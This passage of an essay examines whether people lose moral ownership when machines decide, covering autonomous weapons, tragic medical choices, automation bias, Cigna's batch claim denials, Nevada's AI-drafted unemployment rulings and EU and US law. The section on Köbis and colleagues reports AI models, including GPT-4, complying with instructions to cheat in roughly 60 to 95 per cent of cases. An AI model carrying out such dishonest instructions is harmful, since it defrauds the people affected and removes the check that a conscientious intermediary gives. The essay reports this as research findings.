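Saxon (2016) makes a similar argument about weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, rejecting the usual complaint that killing by machine in itself violates the dignity of the dead. Soldiers have never owed their enemies a reason for killing them, and Saxon thinks dignity often has more to do with how people live than with how they die. Survivors of Treblinka told the journalist Vasily Grossman that living there was many times more terrible than dying there.

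In Saxon's view, the people whose dignity suffers are the living, who give up the responsibility to think about complex decisions that involve values. Saxon regards reasoning as a human need. Soldiers develop judgement by reflecting on their own and other people's experiences, but autonomous weapons will fight too fast for soldiers to do this or to use the judgement they already have.

In one of Saxon's examples, a little time allowed an officer to find an alternative to shooting. In 1871 Prussian troops had closed the entrances to Paris, and angry civilians were demonstrating. Commanders told their subordinates to shoot as a last resort. One officer later recalled that he "did not care to give that order". He went out and struck some of the demonstrators with the flat of his sabre instead. A machine following a rule might have shown the same restraint, but the officer would then have had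 no part in it.

This argument depends largely on speed, so it fits air combat better than a courtroom, where a judge can usually take another week. Saxon also moves too quickly from the need to reason to the need to reason about killing. Most people never have to decide whether to kill someone, and their personalities don't seem to suffer from it. The argument is more convincing for people who remain in charge of violence but no longer have time to think about it. An officer who must command a battle she can't follow has good reason to feel that her army keeps her there only for show.

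### When every option wrongs somebody

A doctor has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one of them. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, calls this a *tragic choice*, because the doctor can meet her obligation to one patient only by sacrificing her obligation to the other. Danaher argues that people may sometimes do better to leave such choices to machines.

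Some philosophers deny that the doctor faces a real dilemma. They may say that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so she has no duty to save both patients. Or they may say that she should work out which choice does more good, for instance by estimating the years of healthy life each patient would gain, and that she has no further duty once she has done so. Danaher answers with Bernard Williams's view that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. If a man believes he got married on a Friday and then learns it was a Saturday, his old belief disappears. But if he wants both a holiday in Aruba and a summer at New York University, choosing Aruba doesn't end his wish to be in New York. Similarly, even if the doctor chooses correctly, the patient she didn't save still had a claim on her, and Danaher calls what is left of that claim a moral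 remainder.

People may cope with a tragic choice by convincing themselves that it wasn't tragic, which works until they stop believing it. They may accept responsibility and live with the result, which can build character but exposes them to guilt, and to blame from anyone who would have chosen differently. Or they may pass the choice to somebody else, who then suffers in their place. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic posts so that users don't have to.

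A machine could make the choice without suffering from it. But Danaher thinks this relieves people only if they accept that nobody is responsible for how the machine resolves the conflict. Otherwise the burden moves to whoever installed the machine. He therefore welcomes some of the responsibility gaps that most writers want to close. A reviewer for Jotwell who had argued for closing such gaps was delighted by the challenge.

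Danaher limits his proposal to tragic choices and to reliable machines that take account of the competing values. He also concedes that people who delegate too much may let their moral agency waste away, which is close to Susienka's worry. But limiting the proposal to tragic choices may not exclude much. Danaher describes the same kind of conflict when a donor gives to a de-worming charity and so has nothing left for the local homeless. The sentence in the twelve-year case might also count as a tragic choice, because the judge has obligations to the victim, the public and the defendant and can't fully meet them all.

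The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating doesn't get rid of responsibility. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget between treatments, they still chose that way of dividing it. Danaher replies with the case of two farmers who can't agree how to share a field and take their dispute to an arbitrator. They are responsible for going to the arbitrator, but the arbitrator decides how to divide the field, and the purpose of the arrangement is to spare them that decision.

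This is a good reply to Di Nucci but a weaker defence of the machine. The farmers can ask the arbitrator why the stream went to one of them, and the arbitrator is responsible for the answer. If a machine divides the field, the farmers get the same relief, but nobody can answer them. Danaher even thinks a system that hides how it weighed competing values may sometimes be preferable, because making the trade-offs explicit would return the burden to people. Not knowing might comfort the doctor, but it would probably infuriate the family of the patient she didn't save.

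Danaher considers whether drawing lots would do instead, as sailors might on a sinking raft. He accepts that it sometimes would, but thinks that many decisions call for a system that weighs reasons. The difficulty for him is that if the two patients' claims are evenly matched, a lottery relieves the doctor without implying that the loser's life mattered less. If one claim is stronger, somebody could give the family the reason for the choice. Danaher would say that many cases fall in between, because the values at stake have no common measure. His proposal is most plausible for those cases, since even a careful doctor could tell the family little except that she had to choose.

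Much of the harm Danaher describes also comes from blame, which a hospital can reduce without handing the decision to a machine. It can refuse to scapegoat doctors who choose conscientiously, and it can pay compensation from a common fund, as he suggests for harm done by machines. The doctor could then be answerable for her choice without being punished for it. She might still lie awake over it, however, even with these protections.

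### What it costs relatives to decide

The best evidence of this burden concerns families. When patients can't speak for themselves, doctors usually turn to a relative, who may have to decide whether to end treatment. *Systematic Review* (Wendler and Rid, 2011) covers 40 studies of 2,854 people who had made such decisions, mostly about the end of life. In the studies that measured the effects numerically, at least a third of these people suffered emotionally from having decided. They most often described stress, guilt, and doubt about whether they had chosen correctly. The effects typically lasted months and sometimes years.

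*1 in 3 surrogate decision-makers carries lasting emotional burden* (*American Medical News*, 2011) reports that one of the 40 studies found stress levels in surrogates comparable to those of people who had lost their homes to fire. Nine of the studies also found benefits for a few relatives, such as satisfaction at having supported the patient.

We can't tell from these figures how much of the suffering came from the decision. A daughter who agrees to turn off her father's ventilator would still grieve if a doctor or a machine had decided, and Wendler and Rid note that some studies couldn't separate that grief from the distress of deciding. Nine of the studies had response rates below 50 per cent. The results don't apply well to judges, who don't love the people they sentence and who have training and colleagues to help them.

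Relatives often said it helped to know what the patient would have wanted. Wendler concluded that written instructions protect families as well as patients, though only an estimated 5 to 25 per cent of people had left any at the time. Such instructions relieve a daughter's doubt and still let her decide. A machine that could reliably work out what her father would have wanted might do the same. That would be a more modest use of the machine than Danaher has in mind.

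Other kinds of help have been disappointing. *Care intervention on psychological outcomes among patients admitted to intensive care unit* reviews 13 randomised trials of support for people deciding on behalf of critically ill patients, including ethics consultations and advice on palliative care. The support made no consistent difference to depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, so Danaher can fairly say that such help may not be enough.

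But people can find a decision burdensome and still want to make it. In *Experience with hip denervation in non-operative hip fracture care*, an interview study from the Netherlands, relatives of frail patients with broken hips called it burdensome to decide for someone they loved. Yet they valued "having a choice" and wanted to be involved so that the treatment would fit the patient's wishes.

### Sparing soldiers

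In 2010, Bradley Strawser, one of the philosophers who denied in 2015 that machines could exercise moral judgement, argued that armies fighting just wars should use remotely piloted drones where they work as well as crewed aircraft, because a state shouldn't expose its soldiers to unnecessary risks of death. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the philosopher Erich Riesen on the Blog of the APA, extends this principle to guilt, depression and post-traumatic stress. A drone pilot in Nevada can suffer these even though he is safe from enemy fire. Riesen thinks a state would have strong moral reasons to use an autonomous weapon that kept to the laws of war as reliably as a human crew, although other reasons might outweigh them.

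Riesen also wants to protect soldiers from being culpable, whether or not they feel guilty. In his example, an army can kill three terrorists only by bombing a house that also contains three civilians. Either one commander decides, or an eleven-member panel of ethicists, civilians and commanders votes in secret. Riesen prefers the panel even if it is no more likely to be right. If the decision is wrong, he thinks it is better to spread the blame, just as it is better for a hundred people to feel a little pain than for one person to feel a hundred times as much. He expects autonomous weapons to spread blame in the same way, among the people who design, test and regulate them.

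This seems right about distress but doubtful about responsibility. Those who vote to bomb the house are each responsible for the whole decision, as the members of a sentencing panel are. If they don't feel responsible, the army will have produced what Susienka fears, a decision whose weight nobody notices.

Riesen answers that spreading responsibility might make a drone pilot careless, but not a machine. It could still affect the people who send the machine. Critics of autonomous weapons warn that governments will go to war more readily if fewer of their soldiers come home dead or traumatised. Riesen replies that this objection applies to any weapon that makes fighting safer, and that anyone who raises it needs evidence. Even if the critics are right, a government that relied on its young soldiers' trauma to keep it out of wars would be using those soldiers cruelly. It would be better if,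 as Riesen hopes, guilt moved up the chain of command to the governments and companies that fuel the war, though that will happen only if they accept it.

### What people do when they don't have to say it

Relief can also affect how people behave. In the first experiment in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 Americans did a task with ten die rolls. They earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had seen. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had to let a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

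| Who reported the rolls | What a participant had to do to cheat | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report a false number | About 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Spell out which false numbers to report | About 75% |
| A program that learned from examples | Choose examples that contained false reports | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Turn a dial away from "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

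The researchers repeated the experiment with 801 people, but this time everyone outside the self-reporting group could choose whether to use the program. About half of them did, and their results were very similar. Köbis and colleagues think cheating bothers people less when they can bring it about without saying exactly what they want. For example, someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to write "report a six when the die shows a two".

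The lowest figure may exaggerate the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. Random choice less easily explains why honesty fell among participants who had to spell out the false numbers, a drop the researchers hadn't expected.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or an AI model. In the die task, they weren't clearly more likely to ask the AI to cheat than the human. In a task about declaring income for tax, they meant the AI to declare slightly less than the human, 83 per cent of income against 85 per cent. The agents differed much more. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, human agents complied in roughly 25 to 40 per cent of cases, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models complied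 in roughly 60 to 95 per cent. Explicit prohibitions made the models comply less often, and developers have since replaced these models, which included GPT-4, so the exact rates may not apply to newer systems. But the human refusals show how an intermediary with a conscience can stop a bad instruction from being carried out.

An insurance executive might hesitate to tell a claims reviewer to deny a woman the transplant she needs, and the reviewer might refuse. The executive could more easily set a machine to "control costs" and never think about her. The equal-accuracy assumption rules out a machine with such a goal, but a real insurer has to choose its machine's goals. The danger is smaller for a judge, who doesn't earn more by giving a longer sentence.

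Feeling the weight of a decision doesn't always improve it, either. In *Exploring How Accountability Affects the Medical Decisions We Make for Other People*, participants were more likely to refuse a treatment that carried a risk of death when deciding for someone else than when deciding for themselves. The study found tentative evidence that the thought of having to account for a death made people more cautious. But the patient might prefer the risk to staying ill. Fear of blame may likewise make a judge harsher, when she should be guided by concern for the man she is sentencing.

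### Would the weight matter if it changed nothing?

If a pill removed a judge's distress over her sentences and changed nothing else, she would still own those sentences, just as the cold judge who acts at once on new evidence owns hers. It is hard to see whom she would wrong by taking the pill. Distress therefore seems worth having only for its effects, such as keeping her careful. If she could stay careful without it, Danaher would be right to want her spared.

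Making the decision could still be valuable in itself, but more so for some people than for others. A son who has to decide about his mother's treatment might refuse to hand the choice to a flawless machine, even if he knew it would spare him a year of guilt, because he feels that deciding for her is part of being her son. The judge has no such tie to the defendant. If a machine took over her work, she would lose a role she might value deeply, but courts don't exist to give judges practice in making moral decisions, and she could use her judgement in other ways.

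Jurors are somewhere in between. They don't know the defendant, but jury service is one of the few times ordinary citizens make such an important decision on everyone's behalf, which is the kind of participation Dewey wanted. Like a son called by the hospital, they have little choice about deciding, whereas a judge applied for her post and can resign. So the people who benefit most from deciding may also have the best claim to be relieved of it.

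A hospital could respect both by asking the son whether he wants to decide, and finding somebody else if he doesn't. He would keep the choice that the Dutch relatives valued, but nobody would force him to make it. If he declined and the hospital gave the decision to a machine, he would be relieved of it, but his mother might still have a complaint, because he can't waive whatever the hospital owes her.

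## Is a human signature on a machine's recommendation enough?

The hospital could try to address the mother's complaint by having a doctor approve whatever the machine chooses. Most laws about automated decisions similarly let a machine recommend what to do, provided that a person stays involved.

Suppose the court in the twelve-year case keeps its judge but gives her a machine's recommendation along with the file. She reads the file, hears the defendant and settles on twelve years, then looks at the recommendation and finds that it is also twelve. She owns this sentence as fully as she would have without the machine. Another judge might look at the recommendation first, check that it falls between eight and fifteen years, and sign. This second judge could have chosen ten years but never considered it. The defendant can't tell from the signature whether his judge reached the sentence herself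 or only checked that the machine's recommendation was within the range.

### Why reviewers defer

Careful people can also end up like the second judge. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues had people watch the gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some also had a computer that usually warned them when a gauge needed attention. When the computer gave no warning, they missed far more of these events than people who had only the gauges. When it recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, many took it anyway, although they knew the gauges were reliable.

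Both mistakes can happen with documents. If a machine's draft leaves out a letter from a claimant's employer, the reviewer may never look for it. If the draft lists the claimant as having resigned, the reviewer may accept this even though the transcript shows she was fired. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, Pasquale (2025) mentions court orders that staff of two American federal judges drafted with AI. The orders misquoted state law and referred to people who did not appear in the case.

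People may defer to a machine even on moral questions, where they have convictions of their own. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested this with 165 people in Russia, using dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some participants joined a video call with six actors and answered after four of them had given the same answer, which usually contradicted common moral views. Others heard similar answers, with or without a sentence or two of justification, from a robotic voice that they took for an AI system. The voice that gave reasons swayed people about as much as the unanimous group did, and more than the voice that gave none.

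Nobody's life depended on these answers, and the "AI" was a set of recordings that a researcher played. But the effect of the reasons is worrying, because explanations are the usual remedy for a machine that nobody understands. Reviewers need them to catch its mistakes, and here they made people more willing to accept answers that most people reject.

If the machine and the reviewer are equally accurate, a reviewer who always deferred would make no more mistakes than one who decided alone. But the decision would still have no owner, because the reviewer's own judgement would not have settled it. The machine's accuracy may even make ownership harder to maintain, because someone who has found nothing wrong in the machine's last two hundred drafts will struggle to read the next one as if it might be mistaken.

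In 2022 Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate. Green wanted agencies, before using an algorithm, to show evidence that their reviewers could do the job and to let the public reject the plan. Much of the evidence on oversight then involved simple predictions, such as risk scores. By 2026 a reviewer may instead face a complete ruling in fluent legal prose, which gives them more to check and more that could persuade them.

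### Taking the blame for a machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system's reputation and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Much of the public blame fell on them. The legal scholar Karen Yeung later used the term in a study for the Council of Europe on responsibility for AI.

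Clyde (2021) similarly argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that companies expect people who review machines' decisions to take responsibility without giving them any power. Content moderators at social networks, for example, see only the posts that software sends them, and they tick boxes that match their employer's rules. Clyde thinks the executives who design the process should be responsible instead.

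A reviewer in this position is accountable without being answerable. She may lose her job over a decision, but she can't give the reasons for it because they weren't hers. Having someone to blame does very little for a defendant who wanted someone to explain his sentence. The arrangement is also unfair to the reviewer. Danaher hoped that machines would spare people the burden of hard choices, but she still bears that burden for a choice she didn't make.

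### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled these reviews. Its PxDx list matched tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which the company would pay. When a claim didn't match, a computer marked it for denial, and a company doctor signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

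At that rate, all 300,000 would have taken a hundred hours, and the 121,000 claims that one doctor rejected in two months would have taken about forty. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit."

Even if these doctors could have refused to sign, the power to decide otherwise means little to someone with no information that might change her mind. A doctor who hasn't opened the file can't know what the decision will mean for the patient or endorse it as right for him.

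One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, was a doctor himself. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test, calling it "not medically necessary", although the test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. This was a bad reason, since he could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test, but it gave him something to argue against, which the first letter had not. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his records and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

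Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx does seem closer to a printed table than to the sentencing machine. Somebody decided which diagnoses justify each test, and could answer for those rules as a legislature answers for a mandatory sentence. For a bill of a few hundred dollars, that might be all the respect a patient can demand. The dignity complaint is therefore weaker than it first appears from the 1.2 seconds spent on each case. Patients have a stronger complaint that they were deceived, since a letter with a doctor's signature implies that a doctor has judged the case.

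The reporting also shows that requiring human judgement can protect people by making claims expensive to deny. Former executives said that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to review them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, expecting to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Having a doctor properly review each claim would probably have cost more than that.

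Patients sued, and in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California considered insurance plans that promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna read this as allowing it to use the list to decide claims "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as the judge put it. He found that this reading contradicted the plain language of the plan. He also doubted that anyone could even oversee an algorithm in 1.2 seconds per claim.

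At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. He also found that three of the six, including the woman the case is named after, had never had a claim go through PxDx. Courthouse News reports that he dismissed the demands for the unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. The rest of the case was mainly a complaint that the insurer had broken a promise. As with the jurors in *Caldwell*, honesty might resolve much of that complaint, since an insurer could rewrite its plans to say that a computer decides. State law would then be the insurer's main obstacle.

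The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027. According to *Joint Stipulation* (2026), which lawyers for both sides filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The lawyers proposed 29 October as the date for the patients to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. Another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### Nevada's ten to thirty minutes

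In Nevada, people denied unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing and writes a ruling. The pandemic left a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals. In 2024 the state's employment agency, DETR, hired Google to provide a tool that reads the hearing transcript and the documents and drafts the ruling. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the plan was for the referee to sign the draft if they agreed with it and otherwise revise it, in which case the agency would investigate the discrepancy.

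The agency advertised rulings in five minutes. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, human review adds 10 to 30 minutes, while a ruling without the tool takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The tool may therefore save no time in a simple appeal, but could save nearly two and a half hours in one that would take three. Most of the saving comes from the cases that require the most thought from a referee.

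Even ten minutes is five hundred times as long as a Cigna doctor spent. More importantly, the referee presided over the hearing. Someone who has just listened to a woman explain why she left her job has probably begun to form a view of her case, and knows who will go without money if the claim is denied. If the same referee then checks the draft against what she said, the referee could really own the decision under Nevada's process.

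Whether it does depends on how the referee uses those minutes. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents people at these hearings, told Gizmodo that the tool saves time only if the review is "very cursory". Clyde argues more generally that a company with enough staff to review decisions until they could justify them as their own would not need the machine. This seems right about Cigna, where the only task was to judge, but less clearly right about Nevada, where much of a referee's three hours is presumably spent writing, which a machine could do after the referee has decided. Something may still be lost, because people sometimes realize that a conclusion doesn't hold up only when they write out their reasons.

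The referees also have to resist pressure to agree. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, the consultant Bryan Driscoll points out that they have to second-guess a $2.6 million system their director has championed. A referee who keeps rejecting its drafts will know that this slows everyone down. Driscoll offers no evidence that Nevada's referees have given in to this pressure, but the worry is reasonable.

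If referees do give in, nobody later in the process is likely to make up for it. A lawyer at Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that a court can't substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's. The jurors in *Caldwell* were told that a higher court would check their decision. In Nevada, if a referee defers to the machine and the court then defers to the referee, no person has judged the facts.

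The tool took longer to arrive than the agency's publicity suggested. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, said that the tool had already cut decision times by up to 75 per cent and that referees kept full authority. Yet in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to introduce it within weeks. In tests it had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or overlooked documents. The agency's director said these faults had been fixed. The 75 per cent figure therefore probably comes from tests. By then the backlog that had justified the project had also subsided.

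The agency has since begun using the tool, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). Claimants don't have to consent to its use. State senator Edgar Flores said lawmakers had heard of people who asked to speak to a person during their appeals and couldn't, though this is second-hand and may be unrelated to the tool. Nobody has yet reviewed how often the tool fails or how often referees wrongly defer to it. Lawmakers plan to take up a bill on the state's use of AI in the session beginning on 1 February 2027.

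### What the law requires of the person

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, laws that authorise such decisions, and explicit consent. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

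The word "solely" seems to make Article 22 easy to avoid, and Clyde predicted that companies would do so by setting up review departments. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for her. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee who merely follows the score therefore doesn't take the case outside Article 22, but the court didn't say how much thought the employee would have to give the case to do so.

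In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March 2026, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Many systems for courts, public benefits and credit count as high-risk. An amending law published on 24 July 2026 (Cooley) postponed these duties for such systems until 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Once Article 14 applies, it will make it possible for overseers to own their decisions, but it won't ensure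 that they do. An overseer could have all the abilities it lists and still sign after one second, as thoughtlessly as the bored gunner at the river crossing.

American courts have looked more at what a judge does with a machine's output. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, provided the scores come with written warnings about the program's weaknesses. Judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Eric Loomis lost his appeal partly because the judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

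That is the right test in principle, but a judge may not be able to apply it reliably. A judge influenced by a high score can usually find other reasons for a long sentence afterwards, and may sincerely believe those reasons were decisive. They would be what Tasioulas calls fool's gold. A judge who had written down their intended sentence before seeing the score would be easier to believe.

State insurance laws mostly specify who may refuse a claim. In California, only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that it complied because doctors approved or denied the claims, but the federal judge took the patients' allegations to mean that the list had determined the denials. Since January 2025, California law has also explicitly barred AI tools from denying care on these grounds. An Arizona law that took effect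 in July 2026 comes closer to requiring a person to own the decision, because a medical director must individually review each such denial and exercise independent medical judgement.

Australian courts have described the required thinking in more detail. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a government minister had to consider submissions about land that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred, but he relied on a summary. As Pasquale recounts, the Federal Court held that the minister had to apply "his own mind" to what people had actually written. Staff could help him find the facts and arguments, but he couldn't adopt their view of how much weight those deserved. Justice Susan Kiefel added that he should "appreciate who is making" the submissions. Susienka wants much the same from a judge.

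Pasquale contrasts this with American administrative law, which mainly requires agencies to explain their decisions. Requiring an explanation was a reasonable substitute when somebody had to think to produce one. Now that a machine can write one in seconds, an explanation is much weaker evidence that anyone has considered the case.

### Conditions for owning a joint decision

A reviewer can best guard against deference by reaching a view before seeing the machine's. As soon as a hearing ends, a Nevada referee could take two minutes to write down the likely result and the main reason for it, and only then open the draft. If the two results match, the referee can be fairly sure that the draft didn't determine the decision, and if they differ, the referee has a reason to go back to the evidence. A reviewer can change their mind at that point and still own the decision. For example, a judge who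 moves from fourteen years to twelve because the machine reminded her of the defendant's daughter owns the new sentence, so long as she now thinks it is right.

She also needs the evidence itself and enough time to consider it. The Australian rule is sensible because a referee who reads only the machine's summary is relying on the machine's account of the claimant. Pasquale doubts that a minister with 700 pages of submissions must read every one, but thinks the minister must personally consider the arguments that could decide the case. No fixed number of minutes will suit every case. Ten minutes may be plenty for a claimant who missed a deadline but far too few for one who says her supervisor forced her out.

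Disagreeing with the machine should take the reviewer no more work than agreeing with it. Nevada's investigations may be a good way to improve the tool, but a tired referee will notice that signing ends the task and revising prolongs it. The agency could require a short written reason whether the referee signs or revises. Cigna discouraged disagreement by sending its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

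Managers can check whether referees use their power to depart from the tool's drafts. Nevada's contract requires state workers to find the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. If the tool does no better than that, about twenty of every two hundred drafts will be wrong, and a referee who changes only two of the two hundred is probably missing most of the mistakes. But this check works only if the agency has an independent measure of accuracy. If it counts a draft as correct whenever a referee signs it, the tool will appear to improve as referees stop paying attention. The agency could avoid this by having referees decide a random sample of appeals without a draft.

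It could also copy airports, which test their screeners by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. It could give referees a few deliberately faulty drafts to see whether they were reading, and withdraw the drafts before they reached any claimant. The law professor Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale cites, has reservations about such "thoughtfulness audits" because they cost money and rubber-stamping is hard to define or prove. No audit could show that a referee gave a claimant's life its proper weight, but one could show that a referee can't have done so, as the 1.2 seconds do.

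Finally, the person affected should be able to reach and question the reviewer. This tends to enforce the other conditions, because a doctor who expects to explain a refusal to van Terheyden on the telephone will want to open his file first. It also limits how many decisions one person can own. Cigna estimated that 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, if the doctor who rejected 121,000 claims had spent five minutes on the telephone for each appeal, the calls would have taken about 500 hours, or more than two months of full-time work.

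Few offices could do all this for every decision, and they may not need to. Pasquale accepts automation for simple, low-stakes cases, such as fining a driver caught on camera running a red light, as long as the driver can soon appeal to a person. In such cases the office should say openly that a machine decided. A doctor's name on the letter would lead the patient to think that a doctor had judged his case, and would direct his anger at someone who had barely looked at it. If he knew that a machine had decided, he could ask for a person to consider his case.

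## How much accuracy is a human decision worth, and who may give it up?

Requiring a human to decide may lead to worse decisions. The argument so far has excluded this possibility by assuming that humans and machines are equally accurate. If the machine is more accurate, a court that insists on a human judge may jail people whom the machine would have released.

### The case for judging by results

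In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) proposes testing AI judges in a contest named after John Henry, the railway labourer of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and a group of average human judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts assesses them without knowing which ones the program wrote. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the human ones do. It doesn't have to match the best judge in the country, because the courts couldn't put that judge in every courtroom. To test the program's fact-finding, Volokh would use cases in which the testers already know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later.

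A program could begin by drafting opinions for judges. If they almost never corrected it and it passed the test, Volokh would let it decide alone, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's briefs once it makes her a partner. People who want a human to own the decision worry about a reviewer who approves two hundred drafts in a row. If the reviewer had checked each one, Volokh would treat that record as a reason to remove the reviewer.

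Volokh values a judge's oath and her sense of responsibility only as "means to an end", which is fair and sound results at a reasonable cost. On this view, ownership matters only insofar as it prevents mistakes. Volokh calls this a form of utilitarianism, but points out that people can accept it without being utilitarians about the results themselves. A philosophy department that wanted the best Kantians could use whatever hiring process found them. Similarly, someone who cared about dignity above all could choose the judge, human or not, whose rulings protected it best. This is a good answer to anyone who fears that machines would hand down degrading sentences, but not to Susienka, who thinks that some of the respect a court owes a defendant lies in how it decides.

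Volokh's case looks stronger given how much human judges differ. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgements *noise*, and Tasioulas summarises the three kinds described in their 2021 book *Noise*. A judge may be harsher on the Monday after her football team loses. One judge may be harsher than another on average. Or two judges may be equally harsh on average, but towards different people. The asylum judges who admitted 5 and 88 per cent of their randomly assigned applicants are an example from the book. A fixed program would treat the same application the same way in January and June, whatever it had decided just before. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein think that noise sometimes violates people's rights.

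Some of this variation is unavoidable if judges own their decisions, because another judge might have chosen a different sentence. Courts can reduce the differences with guidelines and appeals, and Kahneman and his co-authors mostly recommend using algorithms to aid human deciders, not replace them. But courts could not remove every difference between judges without also removing their discretion.

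Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, as Sunstein admits. A machine that copied the stricter asylum judge would be perfectly consistent and would refuse 95 per cent of applicants. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, adds that some apparent noise is acceptable, because the values at stake may allow several options, none of them best. Eleven years and thirteen might be equally defensible sentences for the same assault. He also objects that the book treats bail mainly as a prediction of whether someone will abscond or reoffend. A judge may also have to consider how serious the charge is and what will happen to the defendant's children if she keeps him in jail.

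### What ownership would have to be worth

Suppose a court decides 10,000 times a year whether to hold someone in jail until trial. Its judges make 900 mistakes, and a machine would make 700. Assume for now that each mistake keeps someone who should have gone home in jail for fifty days. Keeping the judges means 200 more mistakes a year, or 10,000 more days of wrongful detention. In return, 10,000 people get a decision that a human owns.

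Let *f* be the value of one owned decision, as a fraction of the badness of one mistake. Keeping the judges is worthwhile only if 10,000 × *f* is at least 200, the number of extra mistakes they make, so *f* must be at least 0.02, or 2 per cent. If a better machine made only 100 mistakes, the judges would make 800 more than the machine, and the minimum would rise to 8 per cent. The minimum always equals the difference between the two error rates, so even with a perfect machine it couldn't exceed the judges' own error rate of 9 per cent.

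These percentages are easier to think about as days in jail. Two per cent of fifty days is one day, and 8 per cent is four. A man who doesn't yet know whether the court will get his case right can ask whether he would spend an extra day in jail to have a person decide. Many people might accept one day and hesitate at four. The offenders who told Mandeep Dhami that they preferred a human judge, even one who made more mistakes, would presumably accept some extra time in jail, but Dhami's remark doesn't indicate how much.

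The calculation favours the judges by assuming that they own all 10,000 decisions. If hearings are so rushed that they own only a quarter of them, each of those 2,500 decisions must be worth 8 per cent as much as avoiding a mistake to offset the 200 extra mistakes, or 32 per cent if the comparison is with the better machine. A court that wants to justify keeping human judges therefore has a strong reason to give them more time.

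More time can mean longer queues, however, and people also lose their freedom while they wait. Suppose 6,000 of the defendants eventually go home, but each first spends three days in jail waiting for a judge, while the machine could decide at once. The waiting adds up to 18,000 days in jail, nearly twice as many as the extra mistakes cause.

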